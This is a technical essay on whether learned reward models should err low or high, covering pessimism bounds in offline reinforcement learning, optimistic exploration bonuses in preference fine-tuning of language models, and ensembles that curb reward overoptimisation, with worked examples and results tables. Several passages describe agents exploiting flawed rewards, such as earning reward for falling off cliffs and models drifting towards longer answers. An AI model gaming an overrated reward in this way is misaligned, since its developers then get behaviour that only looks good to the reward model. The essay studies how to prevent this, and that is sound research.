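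A variation on the ten-action example shows how a penalty can prevent bad choices. One familiar behaviour is worth 2 points, and the model rates it correctly. A thousand unfamiliar behaviours are worth 0, and their estimates have independent standard normal errors. At least one of these estimates will almost certainly exceed 2, leading an agent that maximises the raw estimates to pick a worthless behaviour. If the developer subtracts 2 points from each unfamiliar estimate, the agent picks a worthless behaviour only when at least one error exceeds 4, which happens about 3% of the time. Deng, Fu and Wang (2021), in *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same effect with a poor action whose uncertain value estimate exceeds that of the best action until they switch to a lower confidence bound. They add that uncertainty also varies among behaviours within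 the dataset, so the problem can arise there too.

A developer can also be partly cautious by subtracting only a fraction α of the uncertainty. For value estimates, Buckman and colleagues show that the loss is then at most (1 + α)u + (1 − α)M, where u is the uncertainty about the best policy and M is the largest uncertainty about any policy. Since M is at least as large as u, this limit falls as α rises and reaches 2u when α is 1. They still expect the best α to lie between 0 and 1. The formula describes the worst case, and less caution may work better on a typical task.

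### Coverage and the reference behaviour

The guarantee is useful only if b is small along the best policy's trajectories, so the data must cover that policy well but need not cover the others. This requirement is much weaker than having to know the value of every policy, and a developer can often partly meet it by including good demonstrations in the data.

The bound b must also be at least as large as the true error for whatever policy the agent ends up choosing. If a neural network extrapolates badly to that policy and b is too small, step 1 fails and so does the guarantee. If b is larger than necessary, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is a common stand-in for b, including in pessimistic fine-tuning of language models, but it doesn't come with a proof that the true error is smaller.

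Comparisons leave a constant in the returns undetermined, so no finite b is guaranteed to cover the error in the returns themselves. But b can cover the error relative to a fixed reference behaviour. The proof then works as before, because the reference's true return appears in every term for the true return and cancels when we subtract one policy's return from another's.

For example, suppose people compare a new behaviour with the reference 100 times and prefer the new one 73 times. The Bradley–Terry formula puts it 0.99 points ahead, and two standard errors come to about 0.45, which could serve as b. After 1,000 comparisons with the same proportion, b would be about 0.14. If people never compared the two directly but compared each with some common alternative, b would have to cover the uncertainty in both sets of comparisons, and would be about 0.64 with 100 similar comparisons in each.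 If no chain of comparisons connected the new behaviour with the reference, only an assumption that similar behaviours have similar rewards could limit b.

A flat deduction can't replace this calculation, because the amount has to grow with the uncertainty about how a behaviour compares with the reference.

### A learned reward that stays below the true one

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, build the caution into the reward function. Their method, Reward Learning with Pessimism, learns from an expert's actions and not from comparisons. This is inverse reinforcement learning, the search for rewards under which the expert's behaviour is the best possible. Many rewards qualify (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), so the method estimates a formula that generates the whole set:

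r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a) × [1 if the expert never takes a in s, otherwise 0]

Here V assigns a value to each state, E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state, and A is a non-negative penalty. If the agent acts as the expert would, its reward plus the average value of the next state equals V(s). For any other action, the sum is A(s, a) lower, so the expert's actions are optimal whatever V and A are.

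This formula depends on where an action leads and whether the expert would take it, and a fixed dataset leaves both uncertain. The method estimates both by counting cases in the data, then subtracts a bonus b(s, a) large enough to cover both errors. With high probability, the estimated reward is then no higher than the true one for any state and action. The leading term of b shrinks with the square root of the number of times the data contain that action in that state, so four times as much data roughly halves it. For actions missing from the data, b reaches a cap proportional to the episode length.

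Zhao and colleagues call this property monotonicity. They want it because an estimated reward that gives the best policy's return to within ε might still overrate some action that this policy never takes, and the agent would take that action. Monotonicity prevents this by ensuring that a policy's true return is at least its estimated return. A policy that maximises the estimated reward has an estimated return at least as high as the best policy's, which is at most ε below the best policy's true return. The agent therefore loses at most ε, plus an allowance if training stops short of the maximum.

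The authors describe monotonicity as necessary for this guarantee, which is right when the estimate is accurate only for one good policy. If the estimate were accurate to within ε for every policy, an agent that maximised it would lose at most 2ε without any pessimism, but a fixed dataset rarely allows such accuracy. The same paper has an online method that explores the environment first to reach this accuracy.

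The offline method needs a number of episodes proportional to C*/ε². The coefficient C* measures coverage by averaging, over states and actions, how much more often the policy of interest visits them than the policy that collected the data did. The number of episodes needed roughly quadruples if ε is halved or if all the relevant visits become four times rarer in the data. The paper also proves that no method could improve much on the dependence on C* and ε.

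Zhao and colleagues build the true and estimated rewards from the same V and A, so both have the same zero point. A version that learned from comparisons would need a reference behaviour to set that point instead.

### Rewards given wrongly and rewards withheld wrongly

The proofs limit losses in the worst case, but they don't establish how much each kind of error hurts in practice. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), using rewards from vision-language models, neural networks that convert images and text into comparable lists of numbers. Their agents played games with written instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder", and earned extra reward when their behaviour resembled the current instruction. A false positive is a reward for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction, and a false negative is a missing reward for behaviour that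 does.

False positives turned out to be common. The models gave high scores to recordings played backwards and to instructions with a "do not" added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent must collect keys and open doors, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. The researchers' remedy, BiMI, pays a single reward when the similarity passes a high threshold, and reduces the payment for instructions that the model judges fulfilled suspiciously often. They compared these rewards with the game's own reward and with a bonus for novelty:

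| Rewards used in training | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Game reward and novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Game reward and vision-language reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| The same with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The vision-language rewards in the table come from a model that sees only the latest frame, and agents trained with them did worse than agents with no extra reward. The more conservative version tripled the score in Minigrid, a game of simple rooms and objects, and with a novelty bonus it gave the best result in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the survival game Crafter it lowered the score further. Agents there have to drink water repeatedly, and BiMI reduced the reward for this because drinking was frequent. The one-off threshold reward without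 this reduction scored 10.7. Withholding deserved rewards evidently lowers scores too, although the fixed instructions also suited Crafter badly.

Huang and colleagues separated the two errors by building artificial reward models from the game's internal data. One left out a given percentage of the correct rewards. The other kept them all but added small one-off rewards of 0.1 in places covering the same percentage of the map. The added rewards harmed the agents more than the missing ones did. The comparison is fairly loose, though, because removing a tenth of the correct rewards is not an error of the same size as adding false ones to a tenth of the map.

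In a further experiment in *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents had to escape through a door. With a novelty bonus and no instruction rewards, they always succeeded. Correct instruction rewards sped up learning, raising the area under the learning curve from 0.55 to 0.61. Extra rewards for merely coming close to the right places cut the area to 0.18 and the success rate to 73%. When agents could also collect rewards for later instructions before completing earlier ones, they kept walking towards the door without the key, and the success rate fell to 17%.

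The paper treats agents without instruction rewards as a case in which the model withholds every reward, and concludes that false positives are worse than false negatives. But withholding rewards did little harm only because those agents also had a novelty bonus that made them explore. Without the bonus, agents with correct instruction rewards always succeeded, and agents with none never did.

The paper also has a theoretical argument, based on earlier work by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan. It treats the extra reward as a heuristic h(s), a guess at the highest value the agent can reach from state s. Adding the heuristic to the reward changes the task, and the resulting bias is at most:

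(1 − β)γ { E_π*[ Σ (βγ)^(t−1) (V*(s_t) − h(s_t)) ] + E_π[ Σ γ^(t−1) (h(s_t) − Ṽ(s_t)) ] }

V* is the highest achievable value in the original task and Ṽ in the changed one, γ is the discount factor, and β sets how much the agent relies on the heuristic h (less as β approaches 1). The first sum runs along the best policy's path and grows when h is too low there, while the second runs along the learned policy's path and grows when h is too high there. The pessimism guarantee has the same division, with uncertainty about the chosen policy appearing only if the agent maximises the raw estimate.

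Huang and colleagues call a heuristic h pessimistic if every state s has an action whose reward plus the discounted heuristic value of the next state is at least h(s). They prove that the second sum then cannot be positive, and that a single overestimate can break the condition. They only sketch an argument that overestimates may draw the agent to overrated states and lead it to meet more of them on the way, leaving no simple limit on the bias.

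However, the condition requires more than never overestimating. Suppose γ = 0.9 and one step leads to a state worth 1. If the heuristic correctly gives the earlier state 0.9 but gives the later one 0, it overrates neither state, yet 0.9 exceeds the discounted value it assigns to the next state, which is 0. Wrongly withholding a reward can therefore break the condition too. Lower heuristics also raise the first sum, so the proof supports consistently cautious rewards better than it supports the idea that false negatives are harmless.

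The tasks had very sparse rewards, which the authors acknowledge may exaggerate the effect of false positives. With few correct rewards to find, an agent is more likely to pursue even small wrong ones.

### What the person could have done

A related argument concerns the person's abilities. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the arm is so hard to control that the best they can do is spill 75% of the coffee. The robot interprets this demonstration by comparing it with a choice set, the other trajectories it assumes the person could have shown. It models the probability of a demonstration as proportional to exp(β × reward), where β now measures how reliably the person picks the best available option.

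Say the robot starts out equally unsure whether the person wants to save coffee or spill it. The reward is minus the fraction spilled in the first case and plus that fraction in the second, and β is 5. The robot's conclusion then depends on the choice set:

| What the robot thinks the person could have shown | Probability that the person wants the cup upright |
|---|---|
| Spilling 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% (too many options) | 8% |
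| Spilling 75 or 100% (the real options) | 78% |
| Spilling 75% only (too few options) | 50% |

If the robot assumes the person had too many options, it infers that someone who wanted to save coffee would have spilled less. Three such demonstrations would make it 99.9% sure that the person wants to spill. If it assumes the person had only one option, the demonstration is uninformative, and more of them won't help.

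Jonnavittula and Losey prove the general result for a person who always picks the best available option. In the worst case, overestimating the person's choice set makes the robot certain of a wrong reward, while underestimating it leaves the robot with the beliefs it started with. They therefore assume that the person could have produced only the demonstrations they gave and similar or simpler ones, made with noisier, sparser or steadier joystick movements. Ten students tried the resulting method on three tasks with a real robot arm. It estimated the students' intended rewards more accurately than a method that assumed they could demonstrate anything, and the students rated its results higher.

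This supports caution in reward learning, but the caution is about the person's options, not the value of a trajectory. A robot that overestimates those options can underrate the behaviour the person wanted. The problem also largely disappears with comparisons, because the algorithm knows which two clips the person was choosing between. Learning nothing is safe only if the robot's initial beliefs are harmless or it waits for better information before acting.

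### When the data miss the best policy

An obvious objection to the pessimism guarantee is that it is weak when the data cover the best policy poorly. If B(π*) is 50, for example, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 100 points. A conservative agent could therefore behave poorly forever without contradicting the theorem.

Part of the answer is that the proof never uses the fact that π* is the best policy. The same steps work for any other policy π:

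J(π_low) ≥ J(π) − 2B(π)

The agent therefore does nearly as well as the best well-covered policy, which is better than copying the data. Buckman and colleagues give the example of a dataset with a few expert trajectories and many random ones. An agent that imitates the whole dataset will act mostly at random, but a pessimistic agent can still learn to behave like the expert.

Fixed data also limits what any method can do. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, divide the loss of an offline agent into three parts. Spurious correlation is the loss from choosing something that looks good by chance because there is little data on it. Intrinsic uncertainty is the loss from knowing too little about the best policy, and the third part comes from imperfect optimisation. Pessimism removes the first part, but they prove that no method can remove the second.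 For tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the worst-case loss of their pessimistic method matches the theoretical minimum, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task. Their agents observe rewards directly, but learning from comparisons has the same limit when the comparisons don't cover the best policy.

This is a good answer for someone who cares about the worst case and can't collect more data. It is weaker for someone who has reason to think unfamiliar behaviour is often good. In the example with a thousand unfamiliar behaviours, suppose one is actually worth 3 points. The cautious agent picks it about 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the agent that maximises the raw estimates. The cautious agent still does better on average, with 2.1 points to 1.2, because it usually picks the familiar behaviour worth 2. If many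 unfamiliar behaviours were worth 3, the agent that maximises the raw estimates would do better.

Experiments by Buckman and colleagues show both outcomes. They trained agents on fixed datasets from a gridworld and four simplified Atari games, using data collected by policies that ranged from nearly optimal to random. Agents without pessimism did well on exploratory data but badly on data from a nearly optimal policy, which contained little information about the alternatives. Pessimistic agents imitated the nearly optimal policy when trained on its data and improved on more exploratory policies. The exception was the game Freeway, where the pessimistic agent barely improved on the policy that collected the data, while the agent without pessimism came close to optimal play on moderately exploratory data.

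If people can still give feedback, the agent can reduce its uncertainty about the best policy by trying unfamiliar behaviour and having them judge it. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the exploration bonus of online reinforcement learning with its sign reversed.

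## The case for reward models that err high while feedback is still being collected

Suppose an agent has one familiar behaviour, worth 2 points per episode, which the reward model rates correctly, and two unfamiliar ones. The first is worth nothing but is rated 4, and the second is worth 3 but is rated 1. The agent tries the worthless behaviour because it has the highest rating. People compare it with the familiar one and mostly reject it, so the next fits lower its rating. If this takes twenty episodes, the agent loses 40 points relative to the familiar behaviour, which it then goes back to. The good behaviour never has the highest rating, so the agent doesn't try it, nobody compares it with anything, and its rating stays at 1. The agent therefore keeps choosing the familiar behaviour and gets 1 point less per episode than it could, indefinitely.

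While people keep giving feedback, their comparisons tend to correct overestimates of reward but not underestimates, which reverses the advice to assume the worst. The agent should assume the best about behaviour whose reward is uncertain, and let the comparisons lower the rating if it is too high.

### How an underrated response disappears

The effect can be extreme in chatbot training. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy. The reference is typically the model before this stage of training. The best policy under this objective gives a response y the probability

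π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y)/β)

where r̂(y) is the estimated reward. If β is 0.1 and the reward model underrates a response by 1 point relative to the others, the odds of that response fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A response that would have come up once in a hundred answers now comes up about once in two million, so a labeller will almost certainly never see it. If the model overrates the response by 1 point instead, it soon dominates the samples and gets plenty of labels.

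Standard online training has no way to find the lost response. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) call this passive exploration, because the only variety comes from the randomness of the policy's sampling, and they warn that training can get stuck near a local optimum. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a few unlucky comparisons can make a whole region of responses look poor, and the policy then samples it so rarely that the error may last for many rounds.

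### The mirror image of the pessimism bound

As in the pessimism guarantee, J(π) is a policy's true return, Ĵ(π) is its estimated return, and B(π) is the average of b, the limit on the model's error. An optimistic agent chooses the policy π_high that maximises Ĵ(π) + B(π). Its loss relative to the best policy π* has a limit, again in three steps:

1. J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + B(π*), because the estimate for the best policy is at most B(π*) too low.
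2. Ĵ(π*) + B(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π_high) + B(π_high), because π_high maximises this sum.
3. Ĵ(π_high) + B(π_high) ≤ J(π_high) + 2B(π_high), because the estimate for π_high is at most B(π_high) too high.

Together they give:

J(π*) − J(π_high) ≤ 2B(π_high)

The pessimistic agent's loss was limited to 2B(π*). The optimistic agent's limit depends instead on the policy it actually runs, so it can lose much more in a single round. If B is 0.5 for the best policy and 20 for a strange one, the optimistic agent may well choose the strange policy and lose up to 40 points, while the pessimistic agent loses at most 1. But the optimistic agent then collects feedback on the strange policy, which lowers that policy's B. Either the policy turns out to be good, or its inflated score falls below another policy's and the agent switches to that one.

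Suppose there are ten behaviours and b is 1/√(n + 1) for a behaviour that people have already judged n times. Over N tries of one behaviour, the values of b add up to at most 2√N. The total loss over T rounds is therefore at most 4√(10T), however the agent divides its tries among the ten. That is at most 0.4 points per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.04 over 100,000. A pessimistic agent with a fixed dataset has no such guarantee of improvement, because its B(π*) never changes.

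Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, prove both results for comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The loss in each round is at most twice the bonus under the policy the agent runs, and the total loss grows roughly with √T. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes a simple algorithm of this kind. In each round, a labeller compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The algorithm refits the reward to all the comparisons so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty and computes the best policy for the sum.

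### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends mainly on someone labelling what the agent tries. If a developer fits the reward model once and then trains against it for thousands of steps, b never shrinks, and an optimistic agent keeps returning to the behaviour that the model is most wrong about. Optimism is therefore a poor choice for a frozen reward model. The labeller's comparisons must also connect the new behaviour to the reference behaviour.

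The labels also have to reveal the mistake. If the person giving feedback is misled because they can't see error messages, as in the example from Lang and colleagues, more feedback only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

Trying things must also be safe. The bound limits the total loss over many rounds, so the early ones can still be terrible. In the example with ten behaviours, every try loses at most 2 points. If one try can destroy a robot, b must be large enough to include that possibility, and optimism can then favour trying the behaviour to learn whether it does. The argument also assumes that each round starts afresh, so it doesn't apply if a bad try can't be undone.

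Two further, more technical conditions are that b must be at least as large as the error, as with pessimism, and that the agent must be able to generalise. With a million unrelated behaviours instead of ten, the same bound would allow a loss of more than 12 points per round after 100,000 rounds, which is worse than the trivial limit of 2. Bai and colleagues avoid this because their bound grows with the number of features rather than the number of possible responses. Their bound also contains a factor of 2 + e^B + e^−B, where B here limits the size of the feature weights. This factor is large, about 150 when B is 5, because choices between very unequal responses reveal little about the size of the gap.

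### Counting what the model has already tried

Bai and colleagues turn the theory into a training method called count-based online preference optimisation, or COPO. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the best policy, so that each response has an implied reward:

r̂(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + a constant for the prompt

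Raising the probability of a response therefore raises its implied reward. COPO adds a bonus to the DPO objective that raises both for responses the model has seldom produced:

maximise −loss_DPO + α E[1/√(N(x, y) + λ)]

N(x, y) is the number of times response y to prompt x appears in the data so far, λ is a small constant that keeps the bonus finite, and α sets the degree of optimism.

A language model almost never writes the same long response twice, so a literal count would nearly always be 0 or 1. COPO instead estimates the count using random coin flips. Each time a response appears in the data, the algorithm labels it with a fresh list of random values, each +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict them. The best prediction for a response that has appeared m times is the average of its m labels, and the square of that average has an expected value of 1/m. The squared prediction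 is therefore about 1 for a response that has appeared once and about 0.01 for one that has appeared a hundred times. The bonus is the square root of this squared value. The network takes the language model's internal representation of the response as input, which lets similar responses share a count.

Each iteration has four steps:

1. The current model writes a new response to every prompt in the next portion of UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons.
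2. PairRM, a small ranking model, ranks the new response together with the two already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three form a comparison.
3. The counting network trains on the model's responses.
4. The language model trains on the comparisons with the bonus, and the result becomes the reference policy for the next iteration.

Bai and colleagues ran three iterations on two language models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used two baselines, an online version of DPO with no bonus and SELM, which steers the model towards responses with potentially high rewards but doesn't measure uncertainty. AlpacaEval 2.0 automatically compares a model's answers with reference answers, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

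| Result after three iterations | Online DPO | SELM | COPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, length-controlled win rate (%) | 22.2 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Zephyr, raw win rate (%) | 19.9 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| Zephyr, MT-Bench | 7.46 | 7.61 | 7.79 |
| Llama-3, length-controlled win rate (%) | 33.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3, raw win rate (%) | 32.2 | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3, MT-Bench | 8.18 | 8.25 | 8.32 |

COPO did best on all of these measures except the raw win rate for Llama-3. The amount of optimism, set by α, made some difference. On Llama-3, the final length-controlled win rate was 33.8% with α at 0.01, 35.5% at 0.1 and 34.8% at 0.5.

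It is doubtful whether the gains come from the mechanism in the theory. In the first iteration, the new responses come from the starting model, before the bonus has affected it. Yet after that iteration COPO led online DPO by 5.9 percentage points on Zephyr and 2.8 on Llama-3, compared with 4.7 and 2.4 at the end. Most of the advantage therefore appeared before anyone had labelled a response that the bonus encouraged. Perhaps the bonus also helps as a regulariser, for instance by keeping the model from concentrating too quickly on a few kinds of answer.

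The experiment also showed a side effect of rewarding novelty. In the last Zephyr iteration, average response length grew from 1,655 to 1,739 and the length-controlled win rate fell from 27.2% to 26.9%. The authors suspect that the bonus favours long answers because they differ more from earlier ones. PairRM could in principle correct this, but only if it rates needlessly long answers lower. Because PairRM provides the labels, the loop corrects errors relative to its preferences rather than people's.

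Counting how often each response has appeared is also an imperfect way to set bonuses for comparison data. If a labeller has compared two responses a thousand times, but only with each other, both have high counts and small bonuses, even though the data don't show how either compares with a third response. Zhang and colleagues' bonus handles this better because it applies to pairs. They represent each pair by the difference ψ between the two responses' feature vectors and accumulate past differences in a matrix V. The bonus is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), which is large when past comparisons give little information about that difference.

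### A bonus that changes nothing

Not every bonus that looks optimistic makes the agent explore. Several methods for language models start from the idea of fitting a reward model that explains the comparisons and also promises a high score to the best policy:

minimise loss_BT(r) − κ max_π [E r(y) − β KL(π, π_ref)]

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and κ sets the strength of the bonus. Li and colleagues prove that when the policy is trained with the same KL penalty, this objective produces exactly the same policies as the Bradley–Terry loss alone.

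The undetermined constant in learned rewards explains why. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt raises the promised score by 5, but changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the policy's choice of response. A useful bonus has to raise the reward of unfamiliar responses relative to familiar ones. Li and colleagues show that the bonus is harmful for some other measures of distance between policies, because it favours responses that the reference policy already produces often.

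The published methods that began from this objective, including SELM, explore in practice because their implementations approximate it in ways that break the equivalence. Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that provably favours responses the reference policy is unlikely to produce. Compared with DPO without a bonus, the best version with the usual KL penalty raised the win rate over the starting model from 78.4% to 81.0% for one language model and from 73.1% to 75.0% for another.

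The gains were larger on hard mathematics, which is closer to the situation optimism is meant for. The researchers took a set of 17,000 problems and removed those the starting model solved within two attempts, leaving about 12,000 that it rarely solved. A program checked the answers. The table shows how often at least one of sixteen attempts at a test problem was correct, for the version of the bonus with the best average.

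| Test | DPO | DPO with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 29.5% |

### Planning with a bonus

Robotics is a different kind of test, because an agent has to reach an unfamiliar situation before anyone can judge that situation. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines preference learning with planning. Its agent learns a reward model from comparisons, a dynamics model that predicts the next state, and a value function that estimates the reward beyond the planning horizon. Each is an ensemble, so its uncertainty can be estimated.

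At every step, the agent samples 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions, depending on the task, and imagines where each would lead. It gives each sequence the score

Σ γ^t (r̂ + λ_r σ_r + λ_d σ_d) + γ^H (q̂ + λ_q σ_q)

r̂ is the predicted reward at each imagined step, and q̂ is the predicted value H steps ahead. The σ terms are the uncertainties of the reward, dynamics and value models. The λ coefficients set the size of each bonus, and the algorithm tunes them as it runs. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, samples new ones near them and repeats this six times. The agent then takes the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again from the new state.

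The algorithm also selects its questions optimistically. For each candidate pair of segments, every reward model in the ensemble estimates the probability that the first segment is better. The algorithm adds the mean of these probabilities to their standard deviation and requests labels for the pairs with the highest totals. It then fits the reward model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the optimism affects only planning and the choice of questions, and the fitted reward has no upward bias. Once the labelling budget runs out, planning stops and the agent follows a learned policy.

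Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and uses a hammer. A program used the true reward to generate the preferences, with a budget of 500 to 10,000 labels per task. The researchers averaged success over all of training, so a high score requires both fast learning and a good final policy.

UBP2 scored 76.1% on average, while the same system without optimism, called MBP, scored 62.6%. Two methods that learn without a dynamics model did about as well as MBP. Meta-Reward-Net, which adjusts the reward according to how well the value function performs, scored 61.6%, and RUNE, which adds a bonus for disagreement among reward models, scored 60.8%. The gap between UBP2 and MBP was widest in tasks such as opening a drawer, where UBP2 scored 77.7% and MBP 43.7%. RUNE beat UBP2 at pressing the button on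 a coffee machine, 90.4% to 86.2%.

The researchers also switched off one part of the method at a time:

| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| No reward bonus | 75.5% |
| No value bonus | 74.3% |
| No dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of questions | 69.3% |
| No optimism at all (MBP) | 62.6% |

Removing the reward bonus made almost no difference. The reward bonus raised the average by 3.5 points when the value bonus was off and lowered it by 2.7 when the dynamics bonus was off, but with five runs per version, these differences may be mostly noise. The value bonus probably includes some optimism about rewards, since each value estimate trains on the rewards of one ensemble member. Still, the results support exploring where the dynamics are uncertain, and asking about promising behaviour, much more strongly than they support inflating the reward.

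### Reversing the bonus

An agent that has finished learning no longer needs to explore, so it might do better by avoiding uncertainty. Nabail and colleagues tested this on four tasks by multiplying the planner's bonus by −1 at evaluation. Their standard evaluation uses neither a bonus nor a penalty.

| Task | Standard evaluation | Bonus reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee Button | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Faucet Open | 89.5% | 85.9% |
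| Sweep Into | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Drawer Open | 77.7% | 30.8% |

Success fell on all four tasks, although the drop on Faucet Open is small compared with its standard error of 20 points. The paper's tentative explanation is that the ensemble's uncertainty is useful for guiding exploration but measures risk poorly. For example, a robot that has rarely closed its gripper around a drawer handle will be uncertain about doing so, and a planner that avoids uncertainty will avoid the action needed to open the drawer.

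This is evidence against adding caution carelessly at the end, but it reveals little about conservative reward models. The agent learned its reward from data that an optimistic planner had gathered and from questions that an optimistic rule had chosen. Only the planner became cautious afterwards, and nobody trained an agent on a pessimistic reward. The reversed bonus also penalised uncertainty about dynamics and value, and those penalties could account for the entire drop. The size of the penalty came from coefficients that the algorithm had tuned for exploration, and a smaller one might have done less harm. According to the paper, the standard evaluation runs the learned policy while the cautious one uses the planner, which could also explain part of the difference. The tasks contain no disasters for a cautious agent to avoid, so the test could show the harm from caution but hardly any benefit.

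### Sampling a reward instead of inflating it

Maximising the estimate plus the uncertainty can be very hard. In the theory, a policy's uncertainty depends on its average behaviour as a whole, so it doesn't split into a bonus for each step that ordinary reinforcement learning could maximise. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour note in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the problem is computationally intractable even with small numbers of states and actions.

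In each round, their alternative samples a reward from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with a wider spread where the comparisons provide less information. The agent trains on the sampled reward as if it were the true one, and a labeller compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy. Suppose a familiar behaviour has a known reward of 2, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The sampled reward for the unfamiliar behaviour exceeds 2 in about 16% of rounds, and the agent tries it in those rounds. The sampled rewards equal the estimate on average, but they exceed it often enough for the agent to discover behaviours that the estimate underrates.

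The total loss still grows as about √T, but the bound has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, the guarantee is therefore ten times weaker than that of an optimistic method. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with artificial preferences, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. A version that collected trajectories in batches and requested labels only for the most informative pairs needed far fewer comparisons.

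### When the plain estimate explores enough

Language models may not need a bonus. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an algorithm that uses the estimated reward without raising or lowering it. In each round, a labeller compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and the algorithm refits the reward and computes the best policy under the usual KL penalty. They prove that the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. From 1,000 to 1,000,000 rounds, the logarithm of T doubles, while its square root grows about 32-fold. In their simulations, the plain estimate did about as well as more elaborate optimistic methods.

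The KL penalty keeps the best policy from ruling out any response that the reference policy can produce. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any such reward changes each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor of at most e^(1/β). Responses sampled from the reference policy also give labellers another chance to see those that the current policy rarely produces.

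However, the bound contains the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that passive exploration can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β, so the two papers agree more than readers might expect from their titles. Plain estimates work well when the penalty keeps the policy near the reference, but the guarantee becomes very weak when the penalty is small.

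Wu and colleagues also measure loss against the best policy under the penalty, and that policy rarely produces responses that the reference policy almost never gives. If the reference policy produces a correct proof once in a billion attempts and β is 0.1, even the best penalised policy produces it at most about once in 45,000 attempts. An algorithm can therefore meet this standard without ever finding the proof. A developer who wants the model to discover such answers still has a reason to favour optimism, provided someone can check what the model finds.

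## Whether caution belongs in the reward model or in the policy and value function

The pessimism guarantee described earlier holds wherever developers apply the caution. An agent that maximises Ĵ(π) − B(π) learns the same policy whether a developer subtracts b from every score before training or penalises the policy for its average b during training. The choice matters in practice because nobody knows b, so developers have to use a substitute they can compute.

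Some researchers make the reward model pessimistic, while others leave it as fitted and restrain the policy or the value estimates. A pessimistic reward model would be more precise if it worked, because it could allow unfamiliar behaviour that the data clearly support. Restraining the policy is cruder, but it doesn't require knowing where the reward model is wrong.

### Scoring with several reward models

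Ensemble disagreement is the usual stand-in for b. The first study to use it against overoptimisation in language models appeared in 2023. In it, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five reward models and combined their scores in three ways. One was the plain mean, and the other two were cautious:

R_worst(y) = min R_i(y)

R_weighted(y) = mean of R_i(y) − λ × variance of R_i(y)

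Here is a small example with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the mean picks the unfamiliar response because one model overrates it. Both cautious scores reverse the choice. This works only if the models share a zero point. If one model scored everything 10 points lower than the others, it would always supply the minimum, and the other four would have no effect.

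To measure overoptimisation cheaply, the researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the much smaller reward models learned from these labels. In some experiments the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, because human labellers disagree on about that share of pairs. They then optimised a language model with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the model's parameters to raise the score.

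Best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt did not overoptimise either cautious score, but it did overoptimise the ensemble mean when a quarter of the labels were wrong. All three ensemble scores improved on the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

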